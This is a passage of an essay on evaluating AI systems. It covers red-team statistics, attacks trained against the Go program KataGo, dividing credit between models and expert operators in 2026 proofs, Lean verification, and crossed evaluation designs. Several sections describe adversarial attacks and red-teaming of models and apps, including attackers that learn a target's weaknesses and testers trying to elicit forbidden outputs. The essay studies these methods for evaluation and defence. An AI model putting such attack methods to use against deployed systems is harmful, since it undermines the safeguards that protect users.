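A useful record of effort includes the number of people, their hours and attempts, the access they had, and whether they could learn from one another. Wang and colleagues also recorded how much computing their attacks used. Their first attacker took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training, and the second took about 14%. Blocking the passing trick therefore meant that the next successful attack needed roughly a hundred times as much computing. Reporting only the win rates would have shown two near-total defeats and left out this improvement.

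### 300 attempts without a failure

If all 300 of a red team's attacks fail, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%, as with the 300 failed prompts earlier. This assumes that each attack independently has the same chance *p* of succeeding. The chance that all 300 fail is then (1 − *p*)^300, which is 5% when *p* is 0.99% and lower for any higher *p*.

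Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. After *n* attempts with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a failure. If one of the 300 attempts produces a failure, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule is easy to misuse because attempts are rarely independent. Suppose ten people each try 30 variations of their own idea. If the variations of an idea all succeed or all fail, the team has effectively made only ten attempts, and the upper limit is 26%. Automation doesn't necessarily solve this, because thousands of automated attempts may contain only a few ideas. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes AI attackers that were trained against other models and often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

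The limit also applies only to attackers like those in the test. After Wang and colleagues patched the Go program to block the passing trick, the first attacker lost all 1,000 games against it. By the rule of three, that attacker's chance of winning was below 0.3%, and there is no reason to doubt that figure. The newly trained attacker then won all 1,048 games against the patched program, which played without look-ahead. More games against the first attacker would not have revealed this weakness.

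Testing with attackers whose methods are fixed cannot bound the success rate of attackers who learn, however many attempts are made. The attackers in *GPT-Red* tailored their methods to the model they were attacking, and their successful attacks did not always work on other models. An evaluator should therefore let attackers study the current version of the system, including its latest defences, and report how their success rate changes with effort. The evidence from such a test can support a claim like "five specialists found no failure in 200 hours, with unlimited access", but not the broader claim that "the failure rate is below 1%".

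### Giving people the same treatment

Hostile questioning can make competent people fail too. A good lawyer can get an honest witness to contradict herself. Before concluding from a failure that a model lacks some capability, an evaluator should have the same questioners test human experts.

Jones and Bergen's test includes this control, since every game has a real person in it. When the other player was GPT-4.5 with the persona, interrogators took the person for the machine 73% of the time, which shows that humans can fail the test too. But the two players weren't on quite equal terms, because only the model had instructions on what sort of person to be. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as the model if they had played the same introverted 19-year-old.

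Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can give safe medical advice under pressure. Hostile questioners hold 40 conversations with the model and get unsafe advice in six of them. They hold another 40 with doctors, who type their answers in the same window, with the same time limit and reference works. The questioners don't know whether they are talking to the model or a doctor. If the doctors give unsafe advice in four conversations, the model's six failures are little evidence of a weakness specific to the model. If the doctors never give unsafe advice, the model probably lacks something the doctors have.

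The questioners need to look for the doctors' weaknesses from scratch. If they only reuse the six lines of questioning that beat the model, the doctors will have an unfair advantage, because the questioners chose those lines for working on the model. The Go result has the same limitation. Amateurs beat the attackers that beat KataGo, so the amateurs don't share KataGo's particular weakness, but they could have a comparable one that went undetected because nobody trained an attacker against them.

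Nobody could train an attacker against a person the way one was trained against KataGo. That attacker practised on a frozen copy of the program that never learned from a defeat, while a person would start to recognise the trick after a few games. Tseng and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a standard they call "human robust". A program meets it if nobody can make it commit a losing blunder that a human would not commit. KataGo fails this standard, and an evaluator can show that without training an attacker against people.

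Whether a person's memory is an unfair advantage over a model depends on the claim being tested. A doctor who falls for a trick once will probably spot it the next time, but a model that starts each conversation afresh can fall for it repeatedly. Those repeated failures should count against the model when deciding whether to release it, but a comparison of how well the model and the doctor handle an unfamiliar trick should include only the first time each of them meets it.

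## Expert-guided research results and how to divide the credit

In 2026 many mathematicians looked for conditions under which a model succeeds, much as hostile questioners look for conditions under which it fails, and they found proofs of famous open problems. Most of them were experts, so these proofs are the strongest current example of performance that experts were the first to bring out. The theorems are proved regardless of who deserves the credit, but what the proofs show about the models depends on what the people did, which differs a good deal between three results from November 2026.

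### Three proofs and their operators

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is in effect the claim that the prime numbers are spread as evenly as they could be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that after graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told a Turkish broadcaster that proving the hypothesis was his dream.

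In his announcement, Alpöge writes that he had himself and Claude work on combining two ideas from a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem, and steered them to the matching situation in the real one. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That argument depends on a tool from calculus that whole numbers lack. A long chain of transformations called theta lifts took the place of this tool, and Claude suggested using about √X links in the chain for a sum of length X.

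Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain in this step and Claude with its length. Alpöge himself is less specific, writing that the toy setting "led us to examine" such chains, which leaves open who thought of them.

OpenAI deserves some credit too. Alpöge says he recognised one of its published arguments as Stepanov's method with the crucial tool missing. His timeline of the work begins on 6 October. OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis that day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. So part of Alpöge's contribution was recognising how another company's result could be used.

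There is little record of the rest. Alpöge drafted a longer account of how he and Claude found the argument, but after a colleague advised him to get to the point, he instead published a rough timeline of mathematical steps that Claude had compiled. He warns that where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing a machine-written summary that "might make zero sense". He also doesn't say in the announcement which version of Claude he used, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out.

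Expert guidance can also have drawbacks. Alpöge suspects that he built "strange suboptimal choices" into the argument. The original proof runs to about 17 million lines of code. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines five days later. Nobody knows how much of the extra length came from Alpöge and how much from Claude.

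The 2008 Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Its mathematical core is that if the value of a low-degree polynomial varies enough, at least one of its inputs must have a substantial effect on it. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that David Turturean of the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) built a research system around an unreleased Anthropic model, gave it the conjecture and checked the results. The system found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. It built on published work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer.

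Turturean was therefore mainly a designer. PSI's chief executive says the company builds memory systems and simulation tools for research, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. These tools could be as general as the memory settings that helped GPT-6 Astra on the ARC games, or they could contain advice about this kind of problem. It is unclear from the news reports which is true, or who asked for the two improvements. Running the unchanged system on conjectures that Turturean has never studied would help show whether the tools are general.

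The third result is a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network, and "linear time" means that the running time grows in proportion to the network's size. Researchers had known a linear-time algorithm that uses random choices since the 1990s, but finding one that doesn't had been an open problem for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted the algorithm on 23 November. They credit the main ideas entirely to the model GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

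| | Riemann hypothesis | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Minimum spanning trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | Alpöge | Turturean | Presumably the three researchers |
| Who proposed the approach | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | The system, using earlier published work | The model, for the main ideas |
| Who steered or selected | Alpöge, to an unknown extent | Nobody, as far as the reports go | The researchers, minimally by their own account |
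| Who checked the proof | Proof-checking software, run by many outsiders | Proof-checking software, Turturean and outside specialists | The researchers |
| What a reader would still want to know | The prompts, the dead ends and the computing used | What the designer built in | How many attempts and other problems there were |

In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz described Alpöge as "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". This comparison is more useful than a percentage like Lenat's 60/40 split because it suggests a way to find out what the operator added, which is to have other people use the same model. Nobody has done this for the Riemann hypothesis. For the other two results, if the accounts are accurate, the operators did little while the model worked, and less skilled ones might have done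 as well. But "minimal intervention" by three algorithms researchers could still include one remark that no amateur would have made, and like the hint about the chessboard's colours, that remark could be essential even if it was short.

### What a proof checker replaces

A proof that only a few specialists can follow normally has to wait for them to check it. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson said he planned to read it and understand every step. The conjecture was still open seven years later, so that proof evidently didn't hold. When PSI's proof arrived, Aaronson said that he didn't fully understand it but considered it correct, partly because a version of it had passed verification in Lean.

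Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that software can check every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A small program called the kernel does the checking. Different people have written several kernels in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

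Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after Alpöge's release, certifies the proof on four grounds:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The theorem that the code proves is that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools compared it with the theorem.
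- The proof is valid. Several kernels accepted it, including two that come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent kernel checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to help run their checks, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone can repeat his. Someone who can't follow any of the argument can therefore confirm the result with a large enough computer.

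Checking proofs in Lean removes the need for the expert's fifth contribution listed at the start, recognising that an output is good, at least where "good" means "correct". It also lets an amateur make up for clumsy prompting by trying repeatedly, because Lean rejects the failed attempts.

Someone still has to recognize whether the theorem Lean has checked is the one people care about, because Lean can't check that. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who knows Lean would spot this, but other statements are much harder to read. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends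 on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

This mismatch is common. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems among them that come with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came "with Lean" could easily assume it did.

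Lean also checks only finished work. Alpöge could not have used it in October to find out whether his toy setting was promising, because there was nothing to check yet. An amateur with a checker can wait for a proof if the model can sometimes reach one unaided, but if the model succeeds only when someone picks the right direction halfway through, the checker can't replace that person.

A certificate also provides no explanation. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with three AI systems, was 265 pages long in its second draft and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one doesn't fully understand. That is a serious complaint about how mathematicians should work, but the operator's incomplete understanding is evidence of Claude's capability, because someone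 who has yet to master large parts of the argument can't have supplied them.

Until recently, writing formal proofs was an expert skill. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Kevin Buzzard, who introduces the post, says he would not have believed this in 2024.

### The same models with less expert help

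In August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no special training in mathematics asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. РБК-Україна's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів* reports that the model then worked by itself for a day and a half, trying 650 ideas with 60 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task) and producing 31 million tokens. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it unexpectedly improved a bound in a related problem from 41.6% to 67.2%.

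An amateur operator was enough to produce that advance, but judging it required more expertise. The model recommended that a human number theorist check its findings, and two Anthropic mathematicians, including Alpöge, examined them to see what was new and how it related to earlier work. Meanwhile, another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

An untrained operator failed on the Riemann hypothesis in August and a trained one, Alpöge, succeeded in November, but too much else changed between the attempts to show that the operator made the difference. Alpöge worked on the proof for nearly six weeks instead of a day and a half, had OpenAI's October results to draw on, and may have had a stronger model. The comparison fits the view that his guidance was essential only slightly better than the view that a longer run with a newer model would have been enough.

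Expert guidance is not always enough. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a problem in quantum information on which he had proved a partial result in 2016. He had GPT-5.5 work on the remaining part, and it made little progress. About a month later, an OpenAI researcher sent him a write-up of a solution by one of the company's models. Few people could have known more about the problem than Yuen, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain his failure, or at least not all of it. That model was probably better than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's staff may have used far more computing power.

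Other successes needed hardly any instruction. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was told to spend at least eight hours before giving up, and it proved the 50-year-old Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, in graph theory, within an hour. Anyone could have given that instruction, which applies equally well to any problem. The same month, Alpöge announced that Anthropic's Fable had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes him thanking a friend for asking about it and Fable for working during the World Cup final. A counterexample is a set of explicit polynomials that ordinary algebra software can check, so recognising it took no special skill either.

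Choosing the question still required expertise. Someone had to know that these conjectures existed, were open and were worth attempting. Lists of open problems now give amateurs much of that knowledge. In April 2026 *Scientific American* reported that Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, had used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a Paul Erdős problem that had been open for about 60 years. The model's raw proof was poorly written, and specialists had to work out what it meant. Price could get the proof but would have struggled to judge it without them, and a Lean version removes that kind of dependence on specialists.

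These cases make it unlikely that the experts were the main source of the mathematics. People with very different knowledge got major results from several companies' models. Axios' *AI is changing math* lists results by one model, Astra, in fields as far apart as group theory and lattice cryptography. Success has therefore carried over to new problems without a matching supply of new experts, as we would expect if the experts mostly revealed an ability the models already had. It is less clear how far this success extends to tasks outside mathematics, especially those that software such as Lean can't check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models which solve the hardest mathematical problems still struggle to plan a wedding.

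### First Proof and the autonomy scales

Eleven mathematicians tried a more controlled approach in February 2026 with a project called First Proof. They published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already solved all ten, but kept the unpublished answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions. To count as solving one, an AI system had to produce a proof that met the normal standards of the mathematical literature, without relying on people for any mathematical idea or for help isolating the core of the problem.

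The rules allow an operator to run the system but not to think for it. This is hard to enforce because entrants worked in their own offices. OpenAI thought at least five of its model's ten answers were probably correct. Its staff said they had supplied no proof ideas. However, they had asked the model to expand some proofs after feedback from experts, and for some questions they had used their own judgement to pick the best of several attempts. Google DeepMind reported that its system Aletheia had solved six of the ten problems without human intervention, as judged by a majority of the experts who graded each answer, and had returned no solution for the other four. Returning no solution instead of a wrong proof helps users who can't tell good proofs from bad, because an expert would have to spend time checking the wrong one.

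These scores are far out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the design is less dated. Keeping the answers secret rules out a memorised solution, and setting the questions in advance stops entrants from choosing problems that suit their system. However, experts set the questions, and entrants knew that each one had an answer with a reasonably short proof. That is a valuable hint that people working on the Riemann hypothesis don't have.

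Where no such test exists, researchers can at least label who did what. Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in February 2026 with three levels of autonomy: H for primarily human work, C for collaboration between people and AI, and A for essentially autonomous work. A number from 0 to 4 rates the result's significance, from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. On this scale, the Riemann proof would be C4. The spanning tree algorithm would be an A if one accepts the paper's account, and the PSI proof would be an A if one ignores the design of the system.

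Keeping the two measures separate is sensible, because a result's fame doesn't show how independently the model worked. But C is far too broad, since it would apply whether the operator found the key idea or just typed "try induction". None of the letters indicates who chose the problem or what the designer built in.

Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, gave much more detail in a paper described in The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. He labeled every paragraph as written by a person or by AI and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The transcripts are more valuable than the labels, because whoever wrote a paragraph may not have come up with its idea. At the other extreme, Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* mentions a proof of another of his conjectures. Its authors acknowledge only that they "discussed ideas with ChatGPT",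 which could mean anything from checking spelling to supplying the main lemma.

### Counting the failures

All of these are successes, and people rarely announce the runs that fail. Yuen's failed run is public because a model later solved his problem, and Anthropic's August failure is public because something else came out of it. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI systems would sweep through thousands of conjectures and that a few of the solutions would be high-profile. The owner of a system that solves 1% of 10,000 conjectures can make the same announcement of 100 solved problems as the owner of a system that solves 100 out of 120.

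*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, whereas people had named this one in advance for decades. This is a good argument because it rules out the suspicion that someone picked the problem after seeing what the model could do, though it doesn't show how many people had tried the same thing with the same model and failed.

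Feng's group published one of the few complete counts, from an earlier project on Erdős's problems. They ran a Gemini-based system on 700 problems that a public database listed as open. An automatic check in natural language, without Lean, left 212 candidate solutions, and human experts could grade 200 of them.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Candidate solutions that experts graded | 200 |
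| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem as intended | 13 |
| Of these, apparently new solutions found by the system | 5 |

The headline "AI solves 13 open problems" would have left out that the success rate was under 2% and that eight of the 13 solutions already existed in the literature. Lean would have rejected the 137 wrong proofs, but it might well have accepted the 50 that were technically correct, since each proved something true under a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't meant. The models tested are now obsolete, and a current one would surely do better.

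To allow such a count for expert-guided work, a log would have to start before the first run, with a dated list of the problems the team plans to try. For every run, including abandoned ones, it would record the model, the harness, the compute used and the outcome. For every expert, it would record the hours spent choosing problems, suggesting approaches, steering, selecting and checking. It would also include the text of each message sent to the model, because a hint that took ten seconds to write could decide the result and barely show in the hours.

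Suppose a team runs an AI system three times on each of 40 problems and solves six, each in only one of its three runs. The success rate is 15% per problem and 5% per run. The team's experts spend 20 hours choosing and preparing the problems, 10 hours steering the system and 50 hours reading outputs, most of them wrong. Those 80 hours come to about 13 per solution. If the team reported only the steering, each solution would seem to take less than two hours of expert time.

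If the team adds Lean and reading time falls from 50 hours to 10, each solution takes about seven hours of expert time, although the model solves as many problems as before. Success per problem and success per expert hour can therefore change separately, and a claim that a model now depends less on experts needs both measures.

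## Evaluation designs that separate the model from the operator

A log like this records what the experts did. To find out how much difference their work made, an evaluator has to compare their results with those of other people using the same model, and with the experts' own results on other models.

### Every model, operator and task

In a fully crossed design, every operator uses every model on every task. Four models, twelve operators and thirty tasks make 1,440 runs. The Riemann proof would be only one run in such a design, which is why it is so hard to divide the credit for it between the model and the operator.

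With the harness fixed, each score is a sum of effects:

Score = μ + M + O + T + MO + MT + OT + MOT + error

- μ is the mean of all the scores.
- M is how far a model stands above or below that mean, averaged over all operators and tasks.
- O is the same for an operator. Some people do better with every model.
- T is the same for a task. Some tasks are easier for everyone.
- MO is the extra success a model has with particular operators. A model that works only for experts has a large MO.
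- MT is the extra success a model has on particular tasks. A narrow model has a large MT.
- OT is the extra success an operator has on particular tasks, such as an accountant's on tax returns.
- MOT covers success that needs this model, this operator and this task together. If each combination runs only once, nobody can distinguish MOT from the error, which is the luck of a single run.

Full crossing is harder with people than with software, because an operator who has solved a task with one model already knows the answer when she repeats it with another. An evaluator can write matched versions of each task, or have each operator do half the tasks with one model and half with the other, then swap the halves for the next operator. Swapping leaves some combinations of operator, task and model untested, but mixed-effects models, a standard statistical tool, can handle the missing data. Mobility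 Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* recommends them for defence tests, where real operators carry out realistic missions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes them for AI benchmarks.

### More operators or more tasks

Generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, estimates how much each term varies. The models' averages alone would exaggerate the differences between them, because some models get luckier with the operators and tasks in the sample. In a fully crossed design the correction is:

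Variance of M = (MS_M − MS_MO − MS_MT + MS_MOT) / (number of operators × number of tasks)

Each MS is a mean square, the sum of a term's squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. The subtractions remove the variation that the interactions and the error would produce even if the models were equally good.

The next step is to calculate how reliably a planned test would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

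Reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MO/operators + V_MT/tasks + V_MOT/(operators × tasks))

V stands for variance, and V_MOT includes the error. The operator's own effect, O, is absent because a better operator raises every model's score equally. It would matter for predicting the score a new operator will get.

Suppose the variances are 60 for M, 40 for MO, 100 for MT and 400 for MOT (invented numbers). Two operators who each do 100 tasks with every model give a reliability of 0.72. Even with infinitely many tasks, they would reach only 0.75. Ten operators who each do 20 tasks give 0.85 with the same number of runs.

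*Agent Evaluation Reliability* applies the same formula to public leaderboards, with harnesses in place of operators. Adding infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because each leaderboard covers so few harnesses. Many AI tests have thousands of questions and one operator, so they probably have a similar problem.

### Systems A and B

The numbers in this example are invented too. Two systems do the same tasks, with operators who know the answers and with operators who don't.

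| | Operator knows the answers | Operator does not |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 85% |
| System B | 90% | 20% |

The overall mean is 71.25%. On average, A scores 16.25 points above it and B 16.25 below, while informed operators score 18.75 above it. If these effects were additive, A would score 106.25% with informed operators. The interaction of −16.25 points lowers that to the observed 90%. The interaction is as large as the effect of the system, so neither system's average describes its performance well. A test with only informed operators would have shown the two systems to be equal.

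The informed operators may have fed B the answers, or they may only have picked the right one from several attempts. Either could explain B's collapse. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time. To test for selection, the evaluator can give uninformed operators ten attempts and an automatic grader, and see whether B's score returns to about 89%.

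Unfamiliar tasks separate the possibilities further. Each row below is one result the evaluator might get.

| System | Unfamiliar tasks, operator knows the answers | Unfamiliar tasks, operator does not | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 83% | The ability carries over and doesn't need an informed operator. |
| A | 88% | 25% | A could work alone only on tasks that it or its designers had prepared for. |
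| A | 30% | 25% | A's skill is narrow, and an informed operator can't make up for that. |
| B | 88% | 18% | The operator's knowledge is essential on any task, as it was with Hans. |
| B | 30% | 18% | Knowing the answers isn't enough. The operators also relied on something specific to the old tasks, such as practised prompts. |
| B | 88% | 80% | The new tasks are probably easier, or B has seen them before. |

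If the unfamiliar tasks are also harder, a drop in performance on them could be due to either the unfamiliarity or the difficulty. The evaluator can have people attempt the familiar and unfamiliar tasks without AI, then use their results to match the two sets for difficulty.

### Does wording still matter?

Researchers first varied the wording of requests, which is much cheaper than recruiting operators. Mizrahi and colleagues' 2024 study tested each model with many rewritten instructions. PromptEval, mentioned in the first section, estimates a separate effect for each wording and each question, then uses these to predict results for combinations that nobody has run. Both treated sensitivity to wording as a property of the models.

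Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the graders caused much of the variation in scores between prompt wordings. They ran seven models on six tests with 12 wordings each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC games, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The change of grader also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different wordings from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the conventional grader recognises equivalent expressions, the rankings were stable even under conventional scoring.

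This is convincing for average scores, but less so for individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the answers to the 12 wordings were either all right or all wrong for only 52% of the questions. These differences largely cancel out in an average, but the wording can still affect whether a user who asks a question once gets the right answer.

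*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes dramatic swings from trivial changes. Its measure, applied to 50 open models, tracks how combinations of input words contribute to the model's output score. Those contributions can shift a great deal without changing the final answer, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) supports the lower estimates. It compares three prompting strategies and finds that the prompt, including its interaction with the model, accounts for little of the variation.

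*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more questions, wordings and repeated runs reduces the error from each of these sources, but error from the scoring method remains until the evaluator tries another method.

All these studies also keep the content of the request the same. Real operators differ in what they think to mention, as the medical trial showed, so stable performance across paraphrases is weak evidence that a model will perform consistently for different people.

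### How much of an upgrade came from the users

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) separated the model's contribution from its users' by randomly assigning 1,893 people to versions of the image generator DALL-E. Participants were asked to make at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture. People with DALL-E 3 came closer than people with DALL-E 2 by 0.0164 on a similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer.

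The researchers then ran each model on the prompts written for the other. The table shows the gain over DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Upgrading the model while keeping the old prompts gave 51% of the gain. Jahani and colleagues credit the rest to users adapting their prompts.

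But the split depends on the order of the changes. If we change the prompts first, they contribute 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and the model contributes 88%. Averaging the two orders, which gives the Shapley value from the discussion of Eurisko, attributes about 70% to the model and 30% to the prompts. More than a third of the gain is an interaction, since the better prompts helped much more on the model that could use them. So "half the gain came from users" correctly describes what people would lose by keeping their old prompts after the upgrade, but it isn't a general measure of how much users matter.

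A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 silently rewrote their prompts, and the rewriting cut the gain by 58%. GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target picture. Software meant to replace the operator's skill can therefore make results worse when it has no information about what the operator wants.

### Fourteen models and seven harnesses

The largest recent comparison of this kind varies the harness instead of the operator. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 85 professional engineering tasks, such as sizing a building's electrical cables from a folder of drawings and specifications. Twelve of the models ran in seven harnesses and the other two ran in only one, with three runs per task.

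The best score was 50.6%, by Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. With each model in its best harness, scores spread over 50 points. Changing a model's harness moved its score by 0.7 to 12.1 points, with a median of 3.0. Han and colleagues conclude that the model matters far more than the harness.

We can split the variation using their published averages for the twelve models that ran in every harness.

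| Source of variation | All twelve models | Five strongest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 99% | 87% |
| Harness | Under 0.1% | 3% |
| Interaction and noise | 0.9% | 10% |

Each share of variance depends on which models are compared. The first column is so lopsided partly because the twelve models include some that score almost nothing in any harness. The second column is more useful for someone choosing between leading models.

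Switching harness usually changed a model's score little, but an occasional bad match lowered it by more than 10 percentage points. Gemini 4 Argon scored 43.2% in Claude Code but 31.1% in OpenHands, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 28.2% in Claude Code but 17.8% in Hermes. These two models account for more than three quarters of the variation that remains once the model is fixed.

Other studies' estimates of the harness's effect vary widely. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the range of model effects was 5.2 times that of harness effects. *MedicalHarness* ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks and attributed about a quarter of the variation to the harness and its interaction with the model. Zhang and colleagues cite swings of nearly 48 points for a single model on one programming test. These results can all be right, since they come from different models, harnesses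 and tasks, but they rule out any general figure for the harness's share of the variation.

The task can matter more than either the model or the operator. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models with every combination of four harnesses and four safety tests. The interaction between model and test accounted for 58.8% of the random variation, and the reliability of the models' overall ranking was 0.251. That reliability estimate is based on only five models, so its 95% interval is wide (0 to 0.879), but it gives little support to a single safety ranking.

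None of these studies had human operators. They show how to do the analysis, but a small harness effect on engineering tasks doesn't imply a small operator effect.

### NIST's ARIA programme

ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) varies who operates the applications, using the fixed prompts, ordinary users and red-teamers described in the first section. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

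The meal planner's eight fixed prompts were all about Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs. Ordinary users planned a meal around their own diet and preferences. Red-teamers tried to get recipes containing forbidden ingredients or make the application withhold information it should give.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three applications from 19 ordinary users and 51 red-teamers. On NIST's overall scores out of 10, where higher is worse, a television guide that was supposed to avoid spoilers scored 4.29 with ordinary users and 3.55 with red-teamers. The scoring method may explain this, because scores for sessions with people include the testers' own ratings and some extra questions. The ordinary users reported no spoilers but found the guide unhelpful and incomplete.

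A fairer comparison uses only the five questions that trained annotators answered for all three kinds of test. Averaging NIST's published scores for those questions gives:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

Now red-teamers produce more risk than ordinary users in every case, as one would expect. The fixed prompts still predict neither.

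Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's bad result with fixed prompts. Users may have missed problems that annotators saw, the model may handle fixed prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. The first reason can't explain much of the gap in this table, because annotators judged all the sessions.

NIST's ARIA pilot can't rank its three applications, because each did a different task and the scores have no uncertainty estimates. With different tasks, the application's effect can't be separated from the task's. NIST warns against comparing the scores for this reason. Running every application on every task would have separated the two effects. NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026.

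### Seven safeguards

Even a fully crossed design gives wrong results if designers have fitted the system to the tasks or operators supply the solutions. Evaluators can guard against this in seven ways, listed roughly in the order they would set them up.

1. Held-out tasks. These prevent an evaluator from mistaking a prepared solution for the ability to find one. Good tasks are expensive. Han and colleagues report average payments to engineers of $4,663 for each task they wrote and $3,157 for each one they checked and made harder, or about $335,000 for all 85. They are releasing only 29, to keep the rest useful. Secrecy can still fail if tasks leak, and it doesn't prevent the domain-specific overfitting seen with the ARC games. NIST (2026) has begun offering a closed testbed with unseen data, which reduces the first risk but not the second.

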